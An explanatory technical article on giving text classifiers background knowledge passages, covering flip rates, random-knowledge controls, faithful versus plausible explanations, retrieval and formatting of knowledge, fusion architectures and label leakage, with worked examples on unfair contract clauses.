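# Background knowledge in a classifier's input: does it support, explain or change the decision?

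## What it means to give a classifier background knowledge

Text classification assigns a piece of text to one of a fixed set of categories, such as spam or not spam. A program that does this, called a classifier, usually reads only the text it is classifying. Some classifiers also receive a knowledge passage, which is a second text from an outside source, such as an encyclopedia entry on a person mentioned in the first text, a definition of the category, or a moderation rule. Developers add the passage hoping to improve the classifier's decisions. Many also hope it will show readers why the classifier decided as it did, but evidence that the passage improves decisions is not evidence that it explains them.

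A clause in a consumer contract lets the provider "terminate the service or your access to the service for any reason", without notice or liability. A classifier has to label the clause fair or unfair. Ruggeri, Lippi and Torroni (2021), in *Combining Transformers with Natural Language Explanations*, link this clause to a reason from legal experts, headed Unilateral Termination: "the contract or access may be terminated for any reason, without cause". The clause is the item, and the experts' reason is the knowledge passage.

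The label is based on a 1993 European Union directive, consolidated as EUR-Lex's *Council Directive 93/13/EEC* (2022). A term that the consumer had no chance to negotiate is unfair if it violates good faith and significantly unbalances the two sides' rights and duties to the consumer's disadvantage. An annex lists terms that may be unfair, including those that let a seller dissolve the contract at will when the consumer cannot, and those that let a seller end an open-ended contract without reasonable notice or serious grounds. The list is only indicative, and a court must also look at the rest of the contract. Ruggeri, Lagioia and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting and explaining unfairness in consumer contracts through memory networks*, write that sudden termination can harm consumers by wasting the time and stored files they have put into a service.

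The experts' reason mostly restates what the clause does. The link between "may end for any reason" and "unfair" is in the directive, outside the passage. A lawyer makes that link without noticing, but a classifier may or may not make it.

### The same classifier with and without the passage

Write x for the clause, k for the passage and f for the classifier. Then f(x) is the label it returns from the clause alone, and f(x, k) is the label it returns from the two together. Over n items, the flip rate is the share of decisions that differ:

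flip rate = (number of items i for which f(xᵢ) ≠ f(xᵢ, kᵢ)) / n

When one passage replaces another, the same count compares f(x, k) with f(x, k′). Engineers who replace an old classifier with a new one call this quantity churn, and *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (2024) gives essentially this formula for two models. Computing it doesn't require knowing the right answers.

How well the flip rate isolates the passage's effect depends on the kind of classifier. A fine-tuned encoder is a smaller language model, such as BERT or DeBERTa, that developers train further on labelled examples of one task. It has to learn how to use a passage, so experimenters normally train two versions, one on clauses alone and one on clauses with passages. f(x) and f(x, k) then come from different weights, so some of the flips may come from the retraining. A sensible check is to train the plain version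 twice and count the flips between the copies. A zero-shot model is a large language model that classifies from written instructions, with no training on the task. Adding a passage only lengthens its prompt, and the weights don't change. Decisions may still vary between runs, so a careful study first reruns the unchanged system. In *Sirius-Tiamat*, Khan and Tiwari (2026) reran a 421-million-parameter encoder with different batch sizes and item orders, and none of 2,294 decisions changed.

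Both kinds remain in use. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (Valdes Gonzalez, 2026) compared encoders of the BERT family with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on four standard benchmarks. The encoders were competitive and often better, at a tenth to a hundredth of the cost and delay. Newer models have since overtaken GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the finding about cost will probably hold longer than the finding about accuracy. A third kind, the typed decision model, first appeared in September 2026 with Jev. The caller supplies a set of options, each with a short label and a written definition, and the model returns a probability for each option without generating any text (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram, 2026, *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models*).

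Whatever the type, f(x) always depends on some knowledge. A language model has parametric knowledge, meaning what its weights hold from training. A large model's training data probably included a good deal of consumer law, so the sentence about termination may add nothing. An encoder trained on hundreds of labelled termination clauses has learned something similar. The comparison is therefore always between a model's own knowledge and that knowledge plus a passage.

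### Scores

Accuracy is the share of items that a classifier labels correctly. It misleads when one label is rare. In the set of 30 contracts that Ruggeri and colleagues used, unfair termination clauses make up 2.3% of the sentences, so a program that never flags anything is 97.7% accurate even though it finds none of these clauses.

Two other measures reveal this. Precision is the share of flagged clauses that really are unfair, and recall is the share of unfair clauses that the classifier flags. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is high only if both are high. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for each label, so the rare label counts as much as the common one. The program that never flags anything gets a macro-F1 of about 0.49. Ruggeri and colleagues, however, use "macro-F1" to mean the F1 on unfair clauses only, averaged over ten splits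 of the data.

The mix of labels in the test set matters just as much. In a comparison on detecting unfair contract clauses, *Text to Trust* (Juttu, Singireddy and colleagues, 2025) reports an F1 of 89.2% for fine-tuned BERT, against 44.1% for GPT-4o and 58.2% for o3-mini, both used zero-shot. These scores are not directly comparable, because BERT's accuracy, precision and recall are consistent with each other only if about half of its test clauses were unfair, while the zero-shot models' figures imply about 11%, the natural share. If BERT kept the same error rates on the natural mix, its F1 would drop to somewhere in the low 60s. The zero-shot prompt also listed kinds of unfairness, such as one-sided changes of terms, so those models were already computing f(x, k) in the notation above.

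### What kind of knowledge

A passage may supply facts about entities, such as that Box is a company that stores its customers' files. Developers take such facts from Wikipedia or from databases like DBpedia. A passage may also supply a commonsense inference, such as that a customer who loses access to a file store loses the files. A common source for these is ConceptNet, a database of everyday relations between concepts. In both cases the passage gives the classifier more information about the world without changing the correct label.

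Label definitions and policies work differently because they define what the label means. If a consumer agency decides that termination on thirty days' notice is fair, the correct label changes for many clauses. A classifier that follows the new policy will lose accuracy if the experimenter still marks it against the old labels, so a falling score can be a sign that the classifier is following the new policy.

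Expert reasons are more specific than a general rule but broader than a single case. The lawyers who worked with Ruggeri and colleagues wrote 28 for termination clauses alone, covering situations such as dormant accounts, unpaid bills and clauses that state no grounds at all. They attached reasons only to clauses they had found unfair, so giving the classifier those attached reasons at test time would reveal which clauses are unfair. The memory networks built for such clauses avoid this by making the same set of reasons available for every clause, fair or unfair.

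### Four claims that come apart

Saying that background knowledge "helps" a classifier can mean at least four things: that the added passage raises accuracy (or macro-F1), that it changes decisions (measured by the flip rate), that it helps because it is relevant, or that it explains the decision. A random-knowledge control tests the third by repeating the experiment with passages drawn at random. If relevance matters, a passage about termination should help with a termination clause, and a passage about volcanoes should not.

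The invented table below has ten clauses and three classifiers, P, Q and R, which agree on every clause when they are given no passage. Clause 4 is the termination clause.

| Clause | Right label | P, Q and R, no passage | P with passage | Q with passage | R with passage | R with random text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | unfair | unfair | unfair | unfair | unfair | unfair |
| 2 | unfair | unfair | unfair | unfair | unfair | unfair |
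| 3 | unfair | unfair | fair | unfair | unfair | unfair |
| 4 | unfair | fair | unfair | fair | unfair | unfair |
| 5 | unfair | fair | unfair | fair | unfair | unfair |
| 6 | fair | fair | fair | fair | fair | fair |
| 7 | fair | fair | fair | fair | fair | fair |
| 8 | fair | fair | fair | fair | fair | fair |
| 9 | fair | fair | unfair | fair | fair | fair |
| 10 | fair | unfair | unfair | unfair | unfair | unfair |
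| Correct | | 7 | 7 | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| Flips | | | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

An experimenter who compared only P's scores would miss the passage's effect. P scores 7 out of 10 and has the same macro-F1 with or without the passage, but four decisions changed: two customers gained a correct warning, one lost a correct warning and one got a false alarm.

The flip rate is at least as large as the change in accuracy, because accuracy can change only on items that flip. It is at most the sum of the two error rates, because two different labels for one item cannot both be right, so every flip involves at least one error. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) also gives this upper bound. For P, these bounds allow zero to six flips. For two classifiers with accuracies of 90% and 91%, the example in *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models*, they allow a flip rate of 1% to 19%.

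Such cancelling happens in practice. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, compressed language models by storing their weights with fewer bits. Accuracy mostly stayed within two points, while up to 13.6% of answers went from right to wrong or from wrong to right. (This excludes changes from one wrong answer to another.) They found that a model's preference for its top option is weaker on the questions it gets wrong, so those answers change more easily. In one 70-billion-parameter model, 5.0% of the right answers changed and 13.2% of the wrong ones. This helps explain why compression didn't spoil many more answers than it repaired. A knowledge passage is a different sort of disturbance, but it should also be able to tip a borderline decision easily either way.

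Q received a fitting passage for clause 4 and still called the clause fair. The passage may have had no effect on Q, the same knowledge may already have been in Q's weights, or the probability of "unfair" may have risen without crossing the threshold. Azizi and colleagues found something similar when they deleted every definition from the requests to one typed decision model. Accuracy hardly changed, with figures of 0.8559 and 0.8487. When the option names were replaced by A and B, the definitions alone supported an accuracy of 0.7971, so they were usable but the ordinary option names had made them redundant. By the bounds above, accuracies of 0.8559 and 0.8487 fit a flip rate anywhere from under 1% to nearly 30%, so they leave the second claim open.

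Accuracy tables overstate the benefit of background knowledge most for R. Its score rises from 7 to 9 and two decisions change, both for the better, but random text has the same effect. Perhaps any extra text makes R more likely to answer "unfair". The first two claims hold for R, but the third does not.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

Suppose that R flags the termination clause and a website shows the experts' reason beside the warning. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausible explanations, which people find convincing, from faithful ones, which accurately reflect how the model reached its decision. R's explanation is plausible because a lawyer would find it convincing, but it is unfaithful if it credits the content of the passage, since R would have made the same decision with any text in the passage's place. The reverse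 also occurs. If a classifier flags clauses because they are long, the explanation "this clause has more than forty words" is faithful but not plausible. Length would then be a spurious cue, a feature that correlates with the label in the data without being a reason for it.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement cannot measure an explanation's faithfulness, because people who could see how the model decides would not need the explanation. Better performance by users does not measure it either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users learn to trust answers with highlighted words and so perform better, although none of the highlights reflects how the system decided. They also warn against assuming that a model is transparent because it was designed to be. The same caution applies to background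 knowledge, since a passage's presence in the input shows only that the model could have used it. Because any explanation simplifies, they prefer to measure faithfulness by degree rather than as a yes or no.

Flips are imperfect evidence about faithfulness. If clause 4 is "fair" without the passage and "unfair" with it, the passage affected the label, but perhaps only because it was there and not because of what it said. If the label is the same both times, the model may still have relied on the passage when it was there and on its own knowledge when it wasn't. Researchers have not agreed on a way around such problems. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, in which different tests rest on different assumptions and their results vary with task and model. Language models' explanations of their own decisions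 don't solve the problem either, as *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that training makes them plausible by default.

### Knowledge that only the explanation uses

Background knowledge can also improve an explanation without ever reaching the classifier. Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022), in *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True*, work with classifiers simple enough to write out in logic. One of their examples predicts whether a person earns at least 50,000 dollars. For a person v with prediction c, a "why" explanation is a set S of features that guarantees the prediction, with no feature to spare:

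for every x that agrees with v on S: f(x) = c

For a married salesman with a high-school education, S contains education, marital status, occupation and family relationship. Now add a background rule φ, that every husband is married. The guarantee need only cover people who can exist:

for every x that agrees with v on S and satisfies φ: f(x) = c

Since the relationship "husband" already implies "married", marital status drops out of the explanation. A "why not" explanation is a smallest set of features whose change could alter the prediction. The same rule can make this set larger, because it forbids some changes, such as making the salesman separated while his relationship stays "husband", so more features may have to change together. On the full income data, with a classifier made of ordered if-then rules, the average size of the smallest "why" explanation fell from 7.46 features to 3.65,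 while that of the smallest "why not" explanation rose from 1.00 to 1.60.

The classifier is the same f(x) throughout, so the flip rate is zero and accuracy cannot change. The explanation is still faithful in the strict sense that it provably suffices for the prediction wherever the rule holds. However, Yu and colleagues extract their rules from the training data, and these were on average about 99% accurate on new data, so the guarantee does not cover every case. Their method therefore also lists the rules each explanation depends on, so that a reader who rejects one of them can reject the explanation too.

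## How the knowledge is chosen, put into words and joined to the input

The background rules of Yu and colleagues affect only the explanation. Most developers want the knowledge to reach the classifier itself, which takes more work than the notation f(x, k) suggests. A program has to choose knowledge k that suits the input x, put it into words if it comes from a database, and join the two texts somewhere in the computation. Whichever step goes wrong, an accuracy table shows only that the knowledge didn't help.

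### Choosing a passage

For facts about people, companies and places, developers usually start from names. Entity linking finds the names in a text and matches each one to an entry in a knowledge base. Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Knowledge Injection Frameworks*, write the step as

(m, kₑ) = h(x, G)

where the linking tool h takes the text x and the database G, and returns the mentions m and their entries kₑ. In a sentence about WorldCom's rival AT&T, a tool such as TagMe would match "AT&T" to the company's entry, and the program would then fetch what the database holds about it.

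Names are ambiguous, so in "Box may terminate the service" a linker can match "Box" to the entry for the container or the shrub instead of the company. Even the right entry can contain irrelevant facts, such as the year Box was founded, which has no bearing on whether its contract is fair. Bhana and van Zyl (2022), in *Knowledge Graph Fusion for Language Model Fine-tuning*, added database facts to English sentences for BERT and found that the facts introduced noise and that a modest number of relevant, high-quality facts worked best. Other texts, such as the termination clause, contain no entity to link, so this method would return an empty passage.

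Dense retrieval doesn't need names. An embedding model turns every text into a vector, a list of hundreds of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The program compares the item's vector q with each passage's vector p by the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(q, p) = (q · p) / (‖q‖ ‖p‖)

It then keeps the k passages with the highest scores, called the "top k" (this k is a number, unlike the passage k in f(x, k)). As an invented example with only two dimensions, suppose the termination clause has the vector (4, 3), whose length is 5.

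| Passage | Vector | q · p | Cosine | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Termination without cause | (3, 4) | 24 | 24/25 = 0.96 | 1 |
| Termination for unpaid bills | (5, 12) | 56 | 56/65 = 0.86 | 2 |
| Which court hears disputes | (0, 5) | 15 | 15/25 = 0.60 | 3 |
| How volcanoes form | (−3, 4) | 0 | 0/25 = 0 | 4 |

With k = 2, the classifier gets both passages on termination, though the clause has nothing to do with unpaid bills. This error is typical of the method. It finds text on the same topic, but the decision may depend on a distinction within that topic.

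In *More Context, Larger Models, or Moral Knowledge?*, Yeste and Rosso (2026) use classifiers to decide which of 19 human values, such as tradition or personal security, a sentence from a news article or party manifesto expresses. For each sentence, the program retrieves two passages from a knowledge base of 58 short ones: 19 definitions, 25 annotation guidelines and 14 contrasts between related values. At least one of the two was tagged with a correct value for 41.3% of the labelled test sentences, against about 19% for passages drawn at random. The figure dropped to 32.7% when the program searched with the whole document instead of the sentence.

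The tags undercount useful passages, because some guidelines apply to every value and carry no tag. A language model therefore rated 200 retrieved passages, and the researchers checked the ratings. Of these passages, 23.5% bore directly on the right label, 42.0% were related to it and 34.5% were irrelevant. The program mostly confused similar values. For a sentence on the tasks of a national defence force, it returned the definition of societal security, which was the right value, and also that of personal security, the most similar alternative.

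A program can also retrieve knowledge by candidate label, first listing plausible labels for the item and then fetching the definitions or rules stored under them. This knowledge is sure to concern the decision, but if the correct label is missing from the list, the retrieved passages cannot add it.

Finally, a model can write the passage. COMET, from 2019, is a language model trained on triples from commonsense databases. Given a phrase and a relation, such as "loses access to the file store" and "effect", it writes the phrase that completes the triple, perhaps "cannot open the files". It can cover events that no database lists, but its inferences are often generic and cannot be checked against a database entry. General-purpose language models now write longer passages that fit the input better, though they state false things as fluently as true ones. Some systems have them write a new definition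 for every item.

The harm from badly chosen knowledge depends on what is wrong with it. In a test of question answering over database facts, missing facts did far more harm than irrelevant ones. Canedo (2026), in *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering*, gave models 50 facts per question and replaced every fact off the path to the answer with facts about something unrelated. The F1 score changed by 0.003. When Canedo replaced the whole set, including the facts that led to the answer, F1 fell from 0.627 to 0.231, even though the prompt allowed the models to use their own knowledge. Classifiers probably tolerate extra text less well when it is about a neighbouring label, because it supports a wrong answer that the classifier can choose.

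### Triples, sentences and paragraphs

Databases such as DBpedia and ConceptNet store knowledge as triples: a subject, a relation and an object. Language models learn mainly from running text, so developers often turn triples into words first. Here is one triple in three forms:

- Raw triple: (Box, industry, cloud storage)
- Template sentence: The industry of Box is: cloud storage.
- Fluent paragraph: Box stores its customers' files online. Customers can open them from any device, and many firms keep their working documents there.

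The template follows one in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Graphs (GraphRAG)* (2025), a survey of the field. Templates are predictable, but people have to write them by hand. *Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models* (2021) describes a shortcut, flattening the triple by writing its three parts one after the other.

The paragraph reads best but has the weakest link to the database. The triple contains nothing about devices or working documents, so the writer added them. Those additions could well be what helps a classifier, since they suggest what a customer loses when the service ends. In that case, if the writer is a language model, the help comes mostly from its parametric knowledge rather than from the database.

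Rewriting can also change a fact. In *Knowledge-Augmented Language Model Prompting for Zero-Shot Knowledge Graph Question Answering* (2023), retrieval worked better when triples were flattened than when a model reworded them freely, possibly because the model sometimes changed their meaning. Once the facts were in the prompt, the two forms did about equally well. *A Comparative Analysis of Conversational Large Language Models in Knowledge-Based Text Generation* (2024) found that models had more trouble writing cohesive text from many triples than from a few.

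Dai, Hua and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Can Better Understand Knowledge Graphs Than We Thought*, compared the forms directly on question answering. Shuffled raw triples beat rule-made sentences, which usually beat fluent text from a generation model. To rule out bad generated text as the cause, they also compared documents written by people with triples that annotators had extracted from those documents. On questions about Wikipedia documents that needed a single fact, GPT-4 answered 75.5% correctly from the triples and 59.2% from the documents. Dai and colleagues suggest that function words and other filler distract the model. At least part of the gap could also come from the selection of content rather than its format, because they built the questions from the annotated triples, which already left out most of the irrelevant material in the documents.

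The differences are small with newer models. Canedo tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 125 questions, with the same facts written in seven formats. Five formats scored between 0.580 and 0.589. The other two, JSON-LD and RDF/XML, scored 0.503 and 0.495. According to Canedo, only these two gave relations solely as code numbers, such as P166 for "award received". However, Canedo's "prose" is flattened triples with full stops ("Sungkyunkwan University country South Korea."), so the experiment does not test Dai and colleagues' result on fluent text.

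The older *KG-LLM-Bench* (2025) found a spread of similar size, with ordinary structured JSON best at 0.42 and two web-data formats, Turtle and JSON-LD, worst at 0.35 and 0.34. Turtle was in Canedo's top group, however. Canedo counts it among the formats with readable relation names, although the printed sample gives the relations as codes and its comments name only the objects. Readable names may explain the differences in both studies, but neither study tested them separately from the syntax. All of this evidence comes from question answering, where the answer is usually a word in the passage, whereas a classifier must choose a label that may not occur there.

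Format also affected how well models cited their facts. Canedo asked models for the triples behind each answer and counted the share that matched triples in the prompt. Turtle had the highest answer score (0.589) but the lowest share of matching triples (79.6%, against 90.2% for the flattened prose). Canedo calls this share faithfulness, but it is a much weaker property than a faithful explanation, because a model can cite a triple from the prompt that played no part in its answer.

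### Where the two texts meet

A fine-tuned encoder turns its input into vectors, one for each token (a word or piece of a word), and a small final layer turns these into a label. Yeste and Rosso built three versions of such a classifier that differ only in where the passages enter. E stands for the encoder, C for the final layer, and k₁ and k₂ for two retrieved passages.

- Early fusion: C(E(x + k₁ + k₂)). The program places the item and the passages end to end, and the encoder processes them as one text.
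- Late fusion: C(E(x), average of E(k₁) and E(k₂)). The encoder processes each text separately, the program averages the passages' vectors, and the final layer receives that average next to the item's vector.
- Cross-attention: C(A(E(x), E(k₁, k₂))). The encoder again processes item and passages separately. An extra block A then lets every token of the item draw on the passage tokens, with more weight on those that match it best.

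In early fusion, the word "terminate" in the clause can interact with "without cause" in the passage at every layer of the encoder, but the encoder has to process each combination of item and passage afresh. Late fusion needs less computation in use, because developers can compute every passage's vector once after training and store it. However, individual words in the item and passage never interact, and averaging two contrasting definitions may blur the relevant difference between them. Cross-attention lets words interact, though in Yeste and Rosso's version only after the last encoder layer. Early fusion performed best in their tests. It is also the only option of the three for a zero-shot model that developers can reach only through its prompt.

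Joining the passage and the document into one text can exceed the encoder's limit, which is often 512 or 1,024 tokens. If a program puts the passage after a long document and cuts the excess, it removes the passage, and the experimenter may conclude that background knowledge is useless. If the passage comes first, the program cuts the end of the document, possibly including the sentence to classify.

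Yeste and Rosso reserve 200 of 1,024 tokens for knowledge and 824 for the document. They mark the target sentence and add whole sentences on either side of it until they fill the 824 tokens. The version without knowledge also gets 824, so both versions have the same amount of document text. The format of the knowledge affects how many facts fit in 200 tokens. In Canedo's data, 50 triples took 644 tokens as flattened prose and 2,383 as N-Triples, the wordiest format. At those rates, 200 tokens hold about fifteen triples as flattened prose or about four as N-Triples.

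*K-BERT* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) took early fusion further by inserting triples into the middle of the sentence. Given "Tim Cook is visiting Beijing now", the program looks up the names and places the rest of each triple right after its subject, which produces "Tim Cook CEO Apple is visiting Beijing capital China is a City now". An ordinary encoder would process this as a garbled sentence in which Apple is visiting Beijing. K-BERT uses two devices to prevent that.

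The encoder normally knows word order from a position number attached to each token. K-BERT gives the original words the numbers they had before the insertion, and numbers each triple onwards from its subject:

| | Tim | Cook | CEO | Apple | is | visiting | Beijing | capital | China | is a | City | now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place in line | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
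| Soft position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 6 | 7 | 6 |

"Is" now follows directly on "Cook". But "CEO" and "is" share the number 3, so position alone would make them neighbours too. K-BERT therefore also restricts attention, the operation by which each token takes in information from others. Attention computes a score for every pair of tokens and turns the scores into weights. K-BERT adds a "visible matrix" M to the scores first:

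weights = softmax((QKᵀ + M) / √d)

Here QKᵀ holds the scores, d is a scaling constant, and softmax turns each row of scores into weights that sum to 1. A branch is either the original sentence or a single triple with its subject. Mᵢⱼ is 0 if tokens i and j are on the same branch and −∞ otherwise. A score of −∞ becomes a weight of zero, so "Apple" and "China" cannot affect each other. But "Apple" can affect "Cook", and "Cook" can affect the special token the classifier uses to predict the label, so the fact about Apple reaches the label in two steps, as a detail about Cook.

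Liu and colleagues tested the two devices by removing them. In choosing the best answers to legal questions, K-BERT without the visible matrix did worse than plain BERT without any triples. They attribute this to "knowledge noise", added facts that distort the sentence's meaning. They did not test the simpler option of adding the triples as ordinary sentences, which would need no repair of word order. *Combining pre-trained language models and structured knowledge* (2021), a review, recommends this comparison. Fu and colleagues later found that K-BERT does about as well with random triples, so the two devices may have been protecting the sentence from facts that the model hardly used.

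### Rules written from past errors

Two systems from autumn 2026 give a zero-shot model a different type of passage, rules for telling similar labels apart. The two systems get these rules from different sources.

Gupta, Giri and Talur (2026), in *From Confusion to Clarity*, start from the mistakes a plain classifier makes on labelled training data. In this classifier, an embedding model retrieves the ten most similar labels and a language model picks one. They count how often it mistakes label l for label l′, written c(l → l′), and keep the smallest set of such pairs that covers 75% of all errors. The "confusion partner" of label l is the label l′ with the largest c(l → l′) + c(l′ → l).

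A language model writes the rules in three stages. For every misclassified training item, it gets the text, the correct label and the wrong one, and notes which signal in the text should have determined the label. It then condenses all the notes on the same pair of correct and wrong labels into one rule. If the classifier confused the two labels in both directions, the language model merges the two rules into one. Under one rule for an online shop, the classifier should choose "Bar Glasses" when a listing stresses cocktails or double-walled steel, and "Glasses & Tumblers" when it stresses everyday use, juice or dishwasher safety. The rule also includes a note that the word "tumbler" occurs in both.

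To classify a new item, the system retrieves ten labels, adds their confusion partners, which brings the list to 18 to 20 on average, and puts the rules for all pairs on the list into one prompt. Gupta and colleagues tested it on product listings from the Indian shop Flipkart (351 labels), abstracts of scientific papers (the WOS set, 134 labels) and contract provisions (LEDGAR, 100 labels). The open model Qwen3-32B both wrote the rules and classified. The macro-F1 scores, at the finest level of labels, were:

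| Method | Flipkart | WOS | LEDGAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| All labels in the prompt | 65.5 | 56.6 | 57.1 |
| All labels plus labelled examples | too long | 55.0 | 57.8 |
| 20 retrieved labels | 72.3 | 52.4 | 56.3 |
| 10 retrieved labels | 66.7 | 53.4 | 54.3 |
| 10 labels + partners | 74.2 | 53.6 | 58.3 |
| 10 labels + rules | 68.8 | 57.8 | 55.9 |
| 10 labels + partners + rules | 76.7 | 57.7 | 58.9 |
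| Fine-tuned RoBERTa | 81.7 | 80.4 | 78.1 |

Two programs that optimise the wording of prompts automatically, MIPROv2 and GEPA, scored below the plain all-labels prompt on every set.

The full system gains 10.0 points over ten retrieved labels on Flipkart, mostly because its list of labels is longer and better. With the partners already in the list, the rules add 2.5 points on Flipkart, 0.6 on LEDGAR and 4.1 on WOS. Multiplying the reported rates for Flipkart shows how the parts interact. Ten retrieved labels include the correct one for 86% of items, and the model picks wrongly for 15.5% of those, so it gets about 73% of all items right. With partners, the list contains the correct label for 98.1% of items, but the model picks wrongly for 21.9% of those because the new options are the ones it tends to confuse, so it gets 77% of all items right. The rules reduce the error rate to 17.1% and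 bring the total to about 81%.

There was no control with random rules. The closest substitute was a version that rewrote the same knowledge as a separate description of each label. It scored 74.8 on Flipkart, barely above the 74.2 scored without any knowledge, while rules that contrast two labels scored 76.7. Since both versions used the same material, the gain probably comes from comparing the labels directly. The full system's lead over the best rival method on each dataset was statistically significant on Flipkart and LEDGAR but not on WOS.

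RoBERTa, a fine-tuned encoder, did better than the rule system on all three datasets, by 5 points on Flipkart and by about 20 on the others. However, it depends on having many correctly labelled examples. With a tenth of the Flipkart training data, about three examples per label, RoBERTa fell to 31.8 and the rule system only to 70.2. With a fifth of the training labels replaced by wrong ones, RoBERTa scored 61.0 and the rule system 72.1.

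The rules are also readable, so they could be shown to users as reasons for a decision. All three researchers judged 50 Flipkart rules and accepted 87.3% on average, though they were judging their own system. It would be unclear which rule to show, because a Flipkart prompt contains 28 rules on average and a WOS prompt 54. The rules lengthen the Flipkart prompt from 1,344 to 7,139 tokens and roughly double the response time.

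### Rules written from the label names

*Label-Centric Knowledge Retrieval for Zero-Shot Text Classification* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses no labelled data. A strong model, GPT-5.6 Sol, gets the list of labels and a description of the task, but none of the texts to classify. It writes a definition and a set of keywords for each label, and boundary rules for pairs of labels that it predicts will be confusing. A boundary rule might separate computer science (algorithms and software) from electrical engineering (circuits and devices). A small, cheap model then classifies the texts using this material.

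Selection happens twice. The system first ranks the labels for each item in two ways: by cosine similarity between the item and the definitions, and by overlap with the keywords. It combines a label's two ranks, r₁ by meaning and r₂ by keywords, into one score:

score = 1/(c + r₁) + λ/(c + r₂)

The constant c reduces the difference between neighbouring ranks, and λ sets the weight of the keywords. The system keeps the 15 best labels and collects the boundary rules whose two labels are both among them. It ranks these rules against the item in the same way and keeps five. The small model gets the item, the 15 definitions and the five rules.

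Wu and colleagues tested this on scientific abstracts, two sets of customer requests and 719 multilingual books. With the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5-4B as the small model, their system was best on all four sets. With Ministral-3-3B it was best on three, but a prompt with similar labelled examples did slightly better on one set of requests. On BANKING77, a set of questions to a bank in 77 categories, Qwen3.5-4B got 68.8% right from label names alone, 73.0% with a description for every label, 74.8% with one labelled example per label, 75.3% with the most similar labelled examples, and 77.5% with the full system. The shortlist of 15 labels contained the correct one for 97.2% of the questions, so no method choosing from it could score higher than that.

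The experiment includes a control with randomly chosen rules. On BANKING77 the results were:

| Rules in the prompt | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | Tokens for rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.05 | 75.99 | 0 |
| Five random | 76.69 | 75.78 | 360 |
| Five selected | 77.45 | 76.63 | 350 |
| All that fit the shortlist | 77.47 | 76.82 | 2,510 |

With random knowledge as a control, priming is the score with random text minus the score with none, here 76.69 − 77.05 = −0.36 points. Targeting is the score with selected text minus the score with random text, here 77.45 − 76.69 = +0.76 points. Adding rules therefore did slight harm in itself, but choosing relevant ones more than made up for it, for a net gain of 0.40 points, or about 12 of the 3,080 test questions. The selected rules also beat the random ones on the other sets. Scores barely moved between repeated runs, but a gain of 12 questions is small,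 and repeated runs don't show how much the scores would change with a different 3,080 questions.

The control was demanding because the random rules still had to concern two labels on the shortlist. For example, a random rule about bank cards could happen to be relevant to a question about bank cards. Fully unrelated rules might have done more harm, or they might have influenced the model less.

Most of Qwen3.5-4B's gain came from the definitions. Adding the rules helped Ministral-3-3B much more, raising its score from 67.8% with definitions alone to 73.4%. The table above covers only Qwen3.5-4B, so how much of Ministral's 5.7-point gain came from relevance is unknown.

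GPT-5.6 Sol got 86.0% of the questions right when it classified them itself, so the written rules gave the small model only part of that ability. Using GPT-5.6 Sol directly cost $4.11 per thousand questions. The small model cost $0.06 per thousand, plus a one-time $3.40 for writing the knowledge, so it becomes cheaper overall after about 840 questions.

### When the selection step gives the answer away

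A selection step leaks the label when the choice or wording of the passage depends on the correct answer. For example, if legal reasons are attached only to unfair clauses, the presence of a reason reveals the label. Experimenters sometimes do this on purpose. Both Canedo and Dai et al. selected facts with the database query that produces the correct answer. This is harmless when comparing formats, because every format gets the same help, but the absolute scores are higher than a system with a real retrieval step would be likely to reach.

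Using labels to produce the knowledge counts as leakage only when they belong to test items. Gupta and colleagues generate their notes with a prompt that contains the correct label, but only for training items, and then apply the finished rules to test items whose labels stay hidden. The comparison with the all-labels prompt is still uneven, because the Flipkart rules draw on errors in some 12,300 labelled examples and that prompt draws on none. Yeste and Rosso do not use labels in retrieval. Their passages are tagged with the values they describe, but the search ignores the tags, and the knowledge base contains no training or test sentences.

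A subtler leak arises when a model writes the passage after predicting the answer. Suppose that a developer asks a large model for background on the termination clause. The model classifies the clause as unfair and writes, "Clauses that let a provider end a service at will are unfair to consumers." A small classifier receives this passage and answers "unfair". If the small classifier alone is right on 75 clauses in 100, the large model is right on 90, and the small one always follows the passage, its score rises to 90. An accuracy table would show the 15-point gain as the effect of background knowledge, although it came from the large model's verdicts. The 90% is still a real score, because no correct label leaked.

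A random-knowledge control does not detect this. Random passages contain verdicts about other clauses, so the score drops when they replace the selected ones, and the effect of targeting looks large. A better check is to report the large model's own accuracy next to the combined score, as Wu and colleagues do. Their two scores differ widely, and their rules could not contain a verdict on any test item, because the model wrote them before it was given any item to judge. Developers can also have the large model write one passage for every possible label, so that the classifier still chooses the label.

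Retrieval that doesn't use an item's label can still act as a guess at it, because fetching the definition of one label rather than another already classifies the item by similarity. The classifier then tends to favour whichever label the passage describes. In one of Yeste and Rosso's examples, a commissioner concedes that the authorities must handle irregular arrivals better. Without knowledge, the encoder correctly predicted the value of conforming to rules. With a passage on societal security in its input, it wrongly added societal security. The same passage had corrected the label of another sentence in the same document.

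## Classifiers that cite legal reasons from a memory

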